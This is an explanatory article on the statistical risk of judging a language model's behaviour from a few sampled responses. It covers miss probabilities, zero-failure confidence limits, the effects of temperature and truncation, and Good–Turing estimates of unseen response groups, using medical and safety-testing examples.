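# The statistical risk of judging a language model from few samples

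## What is being judged when a few responses are drawn?

A large language model is a program that takes a text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation of it. If someone asks a chatbot the same question in two fresh windows, the answers will usually differ, sometimes only in wording and sometimes in substance. Testing a model is therefore a bit like running an opinion poll. The population is every response the model could give to the prompt, and the sample is the few responses the tester generated. A small sample can give a badly wrong picture of the population.

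A chatbot's answers to the same medical prompt can differ greatly. For *User Beware* (2026), Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues asked six free chatbots for antibiotic doses for patients with failing kidneys, between July and September 2025. Each of the six investigators also gave one chatbot the same prompts three times, in a new browser session each time. As a percentage of the lowest of the three answers, the recommended daily dose varied on average by 50% for OpenEvidence, the most consistent chatbot, 108% for Claude and 469% for ChatGPT. Claude also declined to recommend a dose on some runs. Those models are now old, but newer ones still produce their text by random draws.

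### How a response comes about

A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. Software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares this to throwing a dart at a line segment divided into one piece per token, where each piece is as long as its token's probability and the dart's landing point determines the token. The software appends the chosen token to the text, and the process repeats until it picks a token that marks the end.

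The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model therefore assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and these probabilities form its response distribution. A sample, or draw, is one response taken at random from that distribution, and k is the number of samples per prompt. The samples are independent if every run starts afresh.

The responses being judged depend on the software's settings as well as the model. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) treats the two as one mechanism, because a different rule for picking tokens gives a different distribution over responses. The best-known setting is temperature, T, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to sum to one. For example, suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Temperature 1 leaves these unchanged,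 0.5 makes them roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and 2 makes them roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. A low temperature makes rare tokens rarer without removing them, but many chat systems also use a setting called top-p, which discards the least probable tokens before the draw. A test at one setting can therefore miss responses that users get at another.

At temperature zero, the software takes the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding, so there is only one response to see. Judging the model by that response is mostly fair if the finished product also runs greedily. Otherwise, the greedy response is a single point in the distribution that users will sample from, and it can be unrepresentative. In *Towards a Probabilistic Framework for Analyzing and Improving LLM-Enabled Software*, Baldonado, Bonomo-Braberman and Braberman (2025) had a model translate plain descriptions of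 62 small programs into formal specifications, 30 times each. At temperature zero, the model got 47 right. The most common specification among the 30 runs was right for 49. The totals are close, but the two methods succeeded on different cases. For some descriptions, the temperature-zero output was correct while the runs favoured a wrong specification or scattered widely, and for others it was the reverse. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues more generally for evaluating the whole distribution.

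Some newer models also no longer let testers lower the temperature, so testers have to work with random draws. OpenAI's developer reference page, *Create chat completion*, warns that support for such settings differs by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. A thread on its developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, reproduces an error message in which a GPT-5 model rejects a temperature of 0.2 and accepts only the default of 1. According to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, Claude 5 Sonnet silently ignores the temperature setting.

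### One meaning, many wordings

Counting exact strings is nearly useless, because almost every exact string is improbable, including the most likely one. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.45 at every step. The string made up of the first ten such tokens has a probability of about 1 in 2,900, and real responses run to hundreds of tokens. (Aboulalaâ, who gives this example, reports 1 in 5,900, which fits a token probability of 0.42.)

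People usually care about the content of a response. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) therefore adds up the probabilities of all the wordings that share a meaning. In its example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The model seems uncertain if each wording is counted separately, but the first two answers mean the same thing and have a combined probability of 0.9.

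The same sum works for any notion of sameness, and not only for meaning. A response group is the set of all responses that count as the same for the decision at hand, however different their words. Its group probability, p, is the chance that one sample falls into it:

p(group) = the sum of p(response) over all responses in the group.

Suppose an adult asks a model how much of an over-the-counter painkiller to take, and the responses fall into four groups. The numbers are invented.

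| Response group | Group probability |
|---|---|
| States the correct dose | 0.60 |
| Tells the user to ask a pharmacist | 0.25 |
| Refuses to answer | 0.13 |
| States a dangerous dose | 0.02 |

A model may state the correct dose in 300 different wordings, each with a probability of about 0.002, and the dangerous dose always in the same short sentence, with a probability of 0.02. The model is then thirty times as likely to give the correct dose as the dangerous one. But ranking individual sentences by probability would put the dangerous sentence above every correct one, because it is ten times as probable as any of them.

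How the responses are grouped depends on the decision being made, and the model's distribution over responses is the same under any grouping. Someone who only wants to know whether the model does harm can merge the first three groups, which gives a probability of 0.98 for no harm and 0.02 for harm. Someone who wants to know how often the user gets sound help would combine the correct dose with the referral to a pharmacist, for a total of 0.85. A stricter reader might split the correct group by whether the response also mentions the daily maximum.

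Ilia and Aziz show this with the question "What is a date?". Sampled answers differ in wording, and they still differ after grouping by meaning because the word has several senses. Grouping them by whether they adequately answer the question removes most of the disagreement. Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, group responses by harm. They asked models what to do about a diabetic child's high blood sugar. One kind of failure they counted was recommending immediate insulin without a clear warning about insulin still active from an earlier dose. Two responses can recommend the same dose in nearly the same words, yet only one counts as this kind of failure because the other includes the warning.

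Groups can also be too coarse. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) reran clinical agents, which are models that file orders in a patient's record, on identical inputs. A benchmark can give every run the same verdict, and so put them all in one group, even when the agent files an order that is materially different for the patient each time. With one small model at temperature 0.7, the orders differed in all 43 sets of five runs compared, and in 28 of those sets the difference affected a coded value, a dose or the substance that a test measures.

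Variation between responses can be harmless. *Examiner stratification reveals clinically relevant variability in large language model answers* studied patients' questions about root canal treatment and found that repeated answers changed in wording but kept their core meaning. Examiners still found clinically meaningful differences in how reliable the answers were, so a stable meaning did not guarantee a good answer.

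### Who does the sorting

A judge has to put each response into a group. The judge may be a person, an ordinary program or another language model. Baldonado and colleagues used a logic solver, which checks whether two specifications are equivalent. Kuhn and colleagues used a small model that tests whether each of two answers implies the other. Checked against 300 hand-labelled answers, it was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Healey and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and compared it with a human annotator using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.94 for the final label but only 0.74 for whether a warning was adequate.

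A group probability therefore always depends on the judge. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, had two language models sort responses to harmful requests into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of the responses that both labelled. Over 20 runs, Llama 3.1 8B's responses to the same prompt received differing labels for 32% of prompts with one judge and 27.3% with the other. So some of the apparent variation in a model's responses can come from the judge, though that part need not be large. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), ten runs per patient gave scores with an average standard deviation of 0.192, while the judge's own scores varied by 0.041.

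A judge's errors distort the estimates for rare groups most. Suppose the judge in the painkiller example catches every dangerous dose but also flags 1% of the harmless responses. It will flag about 3% of all responses, and a third of those flags will be false. The same error rate would barely change the estimate for the correct dose.

### Decisions that rest on samples

Safety testing is the plainest case. A tester sends the model a set of risky prompts, a judge labels the responses, and the model passes if few or none of them are harmful. Many such tests draw one response per prompt. Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts through four small open models, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and for 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the label changed at least once. Temperature accounts for some of this. Within a single temperature, the share of prompts whose label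 changed for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.1% at zero to 23.6% at 1. (It isn't zero at temperature zero because of rounding differences in parallel hardware, and because of the judge.)

A system can also use samples to choose an answer by vote, asking the model the same question several times and keeping the most common answer. Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, did this with 230 consumer-style questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, most of them taken from Reddit. They drew five samples per question and sorted the responses into yes, no and "not enough information". Depending on the model, the final answers approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that the labelling rules prohibit. On average, 80.5% to 93.6% of the five samples agreed with the winning answer. This was well above the models' accuracy, so much of the error came from models that repeatedly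 gave the same wrong answer. A vote estimates the model's most probable answer, and when that answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to select it.

Other systems use the spread of the samples to decide whether to answer at all. If ten responses to one question have six different meanings, the system abstains or refers the question to a person. The usual measure of this spread is semantic entropy. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes ten samples as the typical number for computing it. Ilia and Aziz object that spread is a poor sign of error when a question has several good answers. They would rather estimate the share of samples that a judge finds adequate, though the decision would still rest on the same few samples.

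Training also uses samples. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), draws a batch of responses to one prompt, gives each a reward and subtracts the batch's average reward. Training then makes the responses above the average more probable and those below it less probable, which changes the distribution that later responses are drawn from. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) use GRPO to teach a model to produce outcomes, such as heads and tails, in stated proportions. They use a parser to extract the outcome from each response, then compare the frequencies in the batch with the target.

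An ordinary user, unlike a researcher, asks once and acts on the answer. *From Mutation to Medication* (2026) tested whether models endorse a drug even though a patient's mutation confers resistance to it. Over three repeats at temperature 1, the overall endorsement rate moved by at most 4.8 percentage points, but all three repeats agreed on only 75.6% to 88.8% of individual cases. Errors in both directions partly cancel when a researcher averages over many patients, but they don't cancel for a user asking once about one patient.

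### Two ways to miss something

If we draw three responses to the painkiller question, the most likely result is that most of them give the correct dose. The model refers the user to a pharmacist a quarter of the time, but the chance that none of the three responses does so is about 42%. (For independent samples, the chance that k responses all miss a behavior with probability p is (1 − p)^k.) Someone who reads three responses without a referral may well conclude that the model never makes one. Drawing ten responses lowers the chance of missing it to about 6% and costs very little.

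The dangerous dose is easy to miss. Thirty responses are a respectable sample by the standards of most tests, yet there is a 55% chance that none of them contains it. A few more draws would barely lower that chance. Responses that state it matter far more than their small share suggests, because a model that answers this question a million times will state a dangerous dose about 20,000 times.

How much either miss matters depends on the decision. Missing the dangerous group is unlikely to change the result of a vote, because a group with probability 0.02 was very unlikely to win, but it defeats the purpose of a safety test. Missing the pharmacist group doesn't matter for a safety test, because that group is harmless. It does matter to a company that wants to know how often its chatbot sends customers elsewhere, because the company would conclude that this never happens when it happens one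 time in four.

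## How likely is a small draw to miss a group of responses?

One sample misses a response group with probability 1 − p. For independent samples these chances multiply, which gives

miss probability = (1 − p)^k.

In the painkiller example, five samples miss the referral to a pharmacist (p = 0.25) 24% of the time and the dangerous dose (p = 0.02) 90% of the time. The formula works for any set of responses that a judge can recognise. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) uses it to calculate how often a batch of training samples misses a rare subset of the correct solutions to a problem.

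A tester can also start from the miss probability they are willing to accept, d, and solve for k. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^k = d gives

k = ln(d) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

With p = 0.05 and d = 0.05, this is 2.996 / 0.0513 = 58.4, so the tester needs 59 samples.

| Group probability p | Missed by 5 samples | Missed by 10 | Missed by 30 | Missed by 100 | Samples for a 5% miss probability | Samples for 1% |
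|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 9 | 13 |
| 0.2 | 33% | 11% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 14 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 59% | 35% | 4% | under 0.1% | 29 | 44 |
| 0.05 | 77% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% | 59 | 90 |
| 0.02 | 90% | 82% | 55% | 13% | 149 | 228 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 99.5% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For small p, the probability that k samples all miss the group is close to e^(−kp), an approximation that *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025) also uses. Reducing it to 5% therefore takes about 3/p samples. The product kp is the average number of times the group appears in a sample of size k. A tester who draws 100 responses to look for a one-in-a-hundred failure will see it once on average, but will miss it 37% of the time. When kp is far below 1, the sample almost always contains no cases, so sampling can't distinguish a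 probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20, as *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out.

Users of a popular product draw far more samples than any tester. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. That averages one harmful output a day, and the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%. A tester who drew 1,000 samples would have a 99.9% chance of seeing none.

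### Groups and single wordings

A few samples can be likely to include a response from a group even when each response in the group is rare. If a group has probability 0.3 and consists of 300 equally likely wordings, each wording has probability 0.001. Five samples contain at least one member of the group 83% of the time, but any particular wording only 0.5% of the time. A tester who searched them for one expected wording would nearly always conclude, wrongly, that the model doesn't give that answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe wordings such as "computer" and "PC" as competing for a fixed total of probability.

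*Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) drew 1,000 translations of each sentence from several machine translation models. For 37% of the English–German sentences held back from training, all 1,000 translations were different. Depending on the language pair, the translations drawn covered an average of 16.4% to 57.8% of the total probability. So even after 1,000 draws, a large part of the probability belonged to outputs that had not appeared, though many of these were presumably rewordings of translations that had.

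Wrong answers may be harder to find than right ones for a similar reason. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) is based on the idea that the same correct program can be written in many ways, so correct programs form one large group, while errors are spread over many small ones. Suppose 30% of a model's programs are wrong, spread evenly over 30 different bugs. Five samples then have an 83% chance of including at least one wrong program, but only a 5% chance of including any given bug.

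### Missing one of several groups

Testers often want to see every group that matters, and not only one. Adding up the separate miss probabilities overstates the chance of missing at least one group, because the sum counts the cases where the samples miss both groups twice. For two groups A and B, the correct figure is

P(miss A or B) = (1 − pA)^k + (1 − pB)^k − (1 − pA − pB)^k.

Five samples of the painkiller responses have about a 64% chance (0.24 + 0.50 − 0.09) of missing the referral, the refusal (p = 0.13) or both. The calculation adds the chances of missing each group and subtracts the chance of missing both, which would otherwise be counted twice. With three groups, one adds the chances of missing each group, subtracts the chances of missing each pair and adds back the chance of missing all three. The signs keep alternating in the same way for more groups. Five samples contain all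 four painkiller groups only 2.3% of the time.

The sum of the groups' miss probabilities is still useful as an upper limit on the chance of missing any of them. If ten groups each have probability 0.05, keeping each one's miss probability below 0.5% keeps the chance of missing any of them below 5%. This takes 104 samples, compared with 59 to keep the miss probability of a single group below 5%. When the groups' probabilities differ widely, the number of samples needed depends almost entirely on the rarest group. A tester who draws 149 painkiller responses, enough to find the dangerous dose 95% of the time, will almost certainly see the other three groups as well.

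In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) drew ten independent responses to each of 1,000 open-ended questions. They put two responses in the same group if a user who had read one would gain little from the other. The ten responses fell into 3.67 groups on average for GPT-6-Sol and 2.30 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. These counts include only the groups that appeared, so the models may well have more. If each response has a 5% chance of belonging to a group, ten responses miss that group about 60% of the time.

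### The probability still unseen

It is also possible to ask how much of the distribution a sample has missed in total. The missing mass is the combined probability of all the groups that haven't appeared. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, give its expected value:

expected missing mass = the sum of p(1 − p)^k over all groups.

Each group contributes its own probability multiplied by the chance that it is still unseen. For the painkiller responses and five samples, the contributions are 0.006 from the correct dose, 0.059 from the referral, 0.065 from the refusal and 0.018 from the dangerous dose, which makes about 15%. This is also the chance that the next response belongs to a group that the first five didn't show. It is an average over possible samples, and a particular sample can do much worse. Five correct doses in a row, which happens 8% of the time, leave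 40% of the probability unseen. (A tester rarely knows the group probabilities, but can estimate the missing mass from the sample itself.)

The expected missing mass falls to 6% after ten samples and 1.3% after thirty, but a growing share of it comes from the dangerous dose, which is a serious response to miss. That share rises from about an eighth after five samples to 84% after thirty, because by then the samples usually include every other kind of response.

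### What a miss costs

The missing mass weighs groups by how common they are, whereas a decision should also weigh them by how much they matter. If overlooking a group would cost a fixed amount, the stake, then

expected loss from a miss = (1 − p)^k × stake.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a pharmacy chain would lose £1,000 by overlooking the referrals and £1 million by launching a chatbot with an unnoticed dangerous dose. With five samples, the expected loss is about £240 for the referrals and £904,000 for the dangerous dose. With thirty samples, these fall to 18 pence and £545,000. Nearly all the benefit of further sampling comes from reducing the chance of missing the dangerous dose, and how many more samples to draw depends on what each one costs.

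Missing a more common failure often does more harm, because it reaches more users. If the company fixes every failure that a test of k samples reveals, and the chatbot then gives a million responses, the expected number of bad responses from a failure with probability p is 1,000,000 × p(1 − p)^k. This is largest when p = 1/(k + 1), because the test usually catches more common failures and rarer ones do less harm. For thirty samples, the worst value of p is about 0.032, which gives about 12,000 bad responses. The dangerous dose, with p = 0.02, gives about 10,900, which is close to the worst case.

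### How the settings change p

So far p has been a fixed number, but the software's settings change it. If a single choice between two tokens decides which group a response falls into, temperature T changes the probability of the rarer option to

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

At temperature 0.5, a probability of 0.05 becomes 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.9025), or about 0.003. A tester would need 1,083 samples instead of 59 to keep the chance of missing the group to 5%. At temperature 2, the 0.05 becomes about 0.19, and 15 samples are enough.

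The effect of temperature is harder to predict for most groups, because they depend on more than one two-way choice. *Surprise Masking* (2026) derives the general formula, in which the new probability of a piece of text depends on its old probability and on all the alternatives at every token. Lowering the temperature can even make the most probable response less probable, as in this example adapted from *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025). Suppose a model can produce three two-token responses: AB with probability 0.44, BA with 0.28 and BB with 0.28. AB is the most probable response, but its first token, A, has a probability of 0.44, while B has 0.56. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the probability of A to 0.38, and the probability of AB falls to 0.38 too, because only B can follow A.

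A fairly rare response can also become more common at low temperatures. If a model has eleven possible responses, each beginning with a different token, and one has probability 0.10 while the other ten have 0.09 each, the model always gives the 0.10 response at temperature zero.

Raising the temperature therefore does not reliably bring out bad behaviour. In Larsen's refusal tests, the share of responses that fully complied with harmful requests was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1, the highest setting tried. Larsen suggests this may be because responses at that temperature were less coherent.

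Truncation can remove a group entirely. Top-p, for instance, keeps the most probable tokens only until their probabilities add up to a chosen level. According to *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026), all the programs people use to run models offer a rule of this kind. If every response in the group contains a token that the rule discards, the group's probability is zero and no number of samples will include it.

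Temperature and truncation also interact. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) reports that three widely used programs apply temperature before truncation. A low temperature first reduces the probabilities of rare tokens, so the same cutoff then removes more of them, as *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) notes. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) reports that Qwen and DeepSeek recommend temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 for some of their reasoning models. In a choice between two tokens, these values remove any token whose probability at temperature 1 is below about 0.146, so an answer that one in seven responses would contain at temperature 1 would never appear.

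The prompt also changes p. Chatbots increasingly add notes from a user's past conversations to the prompt. When Tan and colleagues did this, the share of questions whose ten responses all fell into one group rose from about 6% to about 34%, averaged over models and memory systems. A test without those notes would have measured different probabilities from the ones these users face.

### Samples that depend on each other

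The formula (1 − p)^k also assumes that the samples are independent. At temperature zero they aren't, so a thousand runs give little more information than one.

Samples can also be dependent in a less obvious way, when something changes between sessions but stays fixed within each. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists several possible causes, including the model version, retrieved documents and server load. Suppose a provider runs two versions of a model and assigns each session to one of them at random, with equal probability. One version gives a dangerous answer 10% of the time and the other never does, so the average is 5%. By the formula, 59 samples should miss the answer about 5% of the time. If all 59 come from one session, they miss it about 50% of the time, because half of the sessions use the version that never gives it.

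Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that dependence of this kind always makes a miss more likely than the formula suggests (for two or more samples). They measure it by ρ, the correlation between two samples, and convert k dependent samples into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number of samples = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

In the two-version example, ρ is only about 0.05, but the 59 samples are equivalent to about 15 independent ones. This conversion is exact for estimating how common a group is, but it doesn't determine the probability of missing the group. If the sessions had the same average rate and ρ but their rates varied smoothly (following a beta distribution), 59 samples would miss the answer about 26% of the time instead of 50%.

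Ordinary repeated sampling seems to produce nearly independent responses. Bay and Yearick compared five sessions in which a small Llama model attempted 500 mathematics problems 256 times each, and estimated ρ for repeated attempts at the same problem at about 0.0007. With that ρ, 59 samples give about as much information as 57 independent ones. The study covered one model on one kind of task with fixed settings, so samples from a commercial service that changes from day to day could still be correlated. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) used a separate request for every sample because responses that a server generates in one batch may be correlated.

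Dependence between samples can also help if it makes them differ more. In an experiment for *The Road Less Traveled* (2025), 500 separate requests produced only 11 distinct solution paths. When the researchers instead asked for several paths in one response, a total of 500 paths included 22 distinct ones at five per response and 80 at ten. Asking for several paths at once is a good way to discover what a model can do, but a path the model writes because it has just listed nine others may be very rare among the responses ordinary users get.

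Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *QuasiMoTTo*, spread the samples out without changing the probability of any response. Drawing a response is like picking a random point on a line segment. Their method picks k evenly spaced points and shifts them all by the same random amount. Each point is still equally likely to land anywhere on the segment, but the points no longer bunch together. On four reasoning benchmarks, the method needed 25% to 47% fewer samples than independent sampling to find correct answers as often.

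Helcig and Jaggi (2026) work out the limit of this gain in *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models*. However the samples are spaced, the chance that k of them include a response from a group with probability p can't exceed kp. Spacing therefore helps most when p is about 1/k. Ten independent samples have a 35% chance of missing a group with probability 0.1, while perfectly spaced ones need never miss it. Spacing barely helps with rare groups. Five independent samples miss the dangerous dose 90.4% of the time, and the best possible spacing would lower that to 90%.

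## What does it show if a response never appears?

In practice the group probability is unknown. A tester who draws k samples and sees no failure wants to know how probable the failure could still be. The sample frequency of zero is a poor estimate, since 82% of the time none of ten responses to the painkiller question gives the dangerous dose. The tester can instead calculate an upper limit on the probability.

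The limit comes from the miss probability. A large p makes a clean sample very unlikely, so the tester can rule out every value of p for which the miss probability is below 5%. The limit is the value at which it is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^k = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

For ten samples, the tenth root of 0.05 is 0.741, so the limit is 26%. If the true probability were higher, ten samples would contain at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

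For larger samples, the limit can be approximated more simply. If a response never appears in k samples, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability is roughly 3/k, because a response with a small probability p has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 3/p samples. Statisticians call this the rule of three, as Painsky (2022) explains in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*.

| Samples, none showing the failure | Exact 95% upper limit on p | Rule of three |
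|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

Five clean responses are therefore compatible with a model that fails nearly half the time. For thirty clean painkiller responses, the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5%, almost five times the true rate of 2%.

Doctors have used such limits for decades. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that a trial with no adverse events does not prove that a treatment has no risk. The same arithmetic applies to a test that sends many prompts once each, except that p is then the average failure rate over prompts of that kind. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that no harmful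 response to 520 prompts gives a limit of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. Kaur recommends that laboratories publish this limit as well as the fact that they saw no harmful output.

A loose limit can still be good enough for a decision. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested an evaluation method on 20 components in a control condition, where any signal would have been false. No signals appeared, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-positive rate. The tolerance, set beforehand, was 20%, so the method passed. The paper adds that this result doesn't prove the method free of false positives and doesn't cover kinds of component that weren't tested.

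### How much prior belief matters

To say how likely it is that p is below 26%, the tester needs a prior, a probability distribution describing what they believed about p before the test. The 95% limit of 26% is calculated without a prior, so it doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that p is below 26%. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior at each value of p by the chance of a clean sample, (1 − p)^k, and rescales the result.

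If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely under the prior, the limit becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/(k + 1)). This is the earlier formula with one extra clean sample, so the limit after ten clean samples is 24% instead of 26%. That prior is odd for a commercial chatbot, because its average failure rate is 50%. If the tester has seen similar models fail about 1% of the time and chooses a prior with that average (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99), the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/(k + 99)), or 2.7% after ten clean samples.

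After the same ten responses, the second tester's limit is a ninth of the first tester's. Almost all of the difference comes from the second tester's prior, which already put the limit at 3.0% before the first sample. After 1,000 clean samples the two limits are 0.30% and 0.27%, so the choice of prior hardly matters.

The prior also changes the estimated chance that the next response is a failure. After k clean samples, that chance is 1/(k + 2) with the first prior and 1/(k + 100) with the second, or about 8% and 0.9% after ten clean samples. Painsky traces the first formula to Laplace, who used it in the 18th century to estimate how likely the sun was to rise tomorrow.

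Sometimes the tester only wants to know whether a model has a particular defect. Kaur writes the update as odds after the test = odds before × likelihood ratio, where the ratio is the probability of the result if the model has the defect divided by its probability if it doesn't. Suppose a defective version of the painkiller chatbot states a dangerous dose 2% of the time and a repaired version never does. Thirty samples without a dangerous dose have a probability of 0.545 if the chatbot is defective and 1 if it is repaired, so they roughly halve the odds of a defect. A tester who was 50% sure of a defect before the test should now be 35% sure, and one who was 90% sure should still be 83% sure.

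Seeing no harmful responses is weaker evidence when the failure is rarer. Kaur compares pairs of failure rates, one half the other. If 520 prompts produce no harmful response, the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate fall by a factor of about 14, but the odds of a 0.1% rate against a 0.05% rate fall by only 23%. In the first comparison, even one harmful response in 520 would favour the lower rate, since a 1% rate would produce about five on average.

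### Failures nobody named in advance

The rule of three applies to a failure that the tester chose before drawing the samples. Testers often look through the responses first and then ask about whatever is missing. Many kinds of response may be missing, and the most probable of them is more likely to exceed the rule's limit than one chosen beforehand.

If the tester starts with a list of M possible failures and draws k samples, then with 95% confidence, each failure that doesn't appear has a probability of at most ln(M/0.05)/k. For ten failures and 100 samples, this limit is 5.3%, compared with 3% for a single failure. M counts every failure on the list, including those that appeared. Colombi and colleagues warn that counting only the unseen ones, which would give a lower limit, breaks the guarantee because which ones are unseen depends on the sample.

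Without a list, the tester can use Painsky's upper limit on the probability of the most probable unseen group, which holds however many groups exist. At 95% confidence, the limit is about 34% for 10 samples, 5.7% for 100 and 0.8% for 1,000. In Painsky's example, 58 new cancer cases among young Māori women in New Zealand included only 37 of the 75 types of cancer in the study, but the other 38 types could still occur in that population.

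The missing response can also be the correct one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 every time, and the correct answer is 1. Ten wrong answers show that the model is unreliable on this question, but a model that gets it right a quarter of the time could still give ten wrong answers in a row.

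### When every sample falls into one group

Some tools check code generated by a language model by having the model write the same program several times and comparing how the versions behave. If the versions behave differently, the tool treats the request as ambiguous or the model as unsure, and may ask the user to clarify. If no version behaves differently, the tool accepts the program.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this idea on three models from 2025. Their procedure draws one program at a time and runs it on a set of test inputs. It stops as soon as a program behaves differently from the first, or after k programs that all behave alike. If all k behave alike, the zero-failure bound applies, with any program that behaves differently counted as a failure. Their default is k = 10, so the probability of drawing a program that behaves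 differently could still be as high as 26%. Getting this limit below 1% takes about 300 samples, which they estimate would raise the cost of one run over 378 short programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 from $13 to $391.

Ten samples were too few to reveal differences in the programs' behavior for many tasks. The researchers used versions of the tasks with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions, so more than one program could be a reasonable answer. All the programs behaved alike for 50% to 73% of the tasks after 10 samples, and for 24% to 62% after 25, depending on the model and the kind of defect in the description.

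Some of these drops look too steep for independent samples. For Qwen3 32B on the ambiguous tasks, the share of tasks with only one group fell from 86% at five samples to 73% at ten and 24% at 25. Tasks that still have one group after ten samples are mostly those where other groups are rare, so the share should then fall more slowly. With independent samples, at least about 45% should have remained at 25. The samples may have depended on each other, or the runs may have differed in some other way. The 26% limit holds only for independent samples.

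Drawing more samples also can't show that the one group is correct. With the original task descriptions, GPT-4.1-mini wrote ten programs that behaved alike and were all wrong on 11.1% of the tasks. With 25 programs, this still happened on 8.5% of the tasks. One task was to find the largest value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the hidden tests required the largest whole number.

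### Learning from the groups seen once

The groups that did appear give some information about those that didn't. If ten responses fall into ten different groups, the eleventh will probably be new as well. If they fall into two groups of five, a new one is less likely. Alan Turing and I. J. Good turned this idea into an estimate at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as Favaro and Naulet (2023) recount in *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem*:

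estimated missing mass = number of groups seen exactly once / k.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times why a houseplant's leaves are turning yellow. The cause given is overwatering in five responses, a lack of light in two, and pests, cold draughts and poor soil in one each. Three causes appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next response will name a new cause is 3/10.

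This works because each of the ten responses can be treated as if it came after the other nine. It would have been new if its group doesn't appear among those nine, which is true of exactly the responses whose group appeared once. The share of such responses therefore estimates how often a further response is new. It estimates the missing mass after k − 1 samples, not k, so it is slightly too high on average, by at most 1/k.

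The estimate is very uncertain for small samples. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, apply it to facts in a model's training data, but the error bound they give holds for any independent sample. With 95% confidence, the estimate is within

1/k + 2.42 × √(ln(80)/k)

of the true missing mass. For ten samples this is 1.7, which is no information at all about a quantity that must lie between 0 and 1. For 100 samples it is 0.52, and for 1,000 it is 0.16 either way.

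Typical errors are smaller than this bound, which has to hold for every possible distribution. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) shows that for large k the average squared error is at most about 0.62/k. At 1,000 samples, that is a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points, even for the least favourable distribution. In simulations for *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025), the estimate stayed close to the true missing mass on two artificial distributions and varied less as the number of samples grew. The estimate is a reasonable way to check whether a large part of the distribution is still unseen, and some corrections to semantic entropy build on it.

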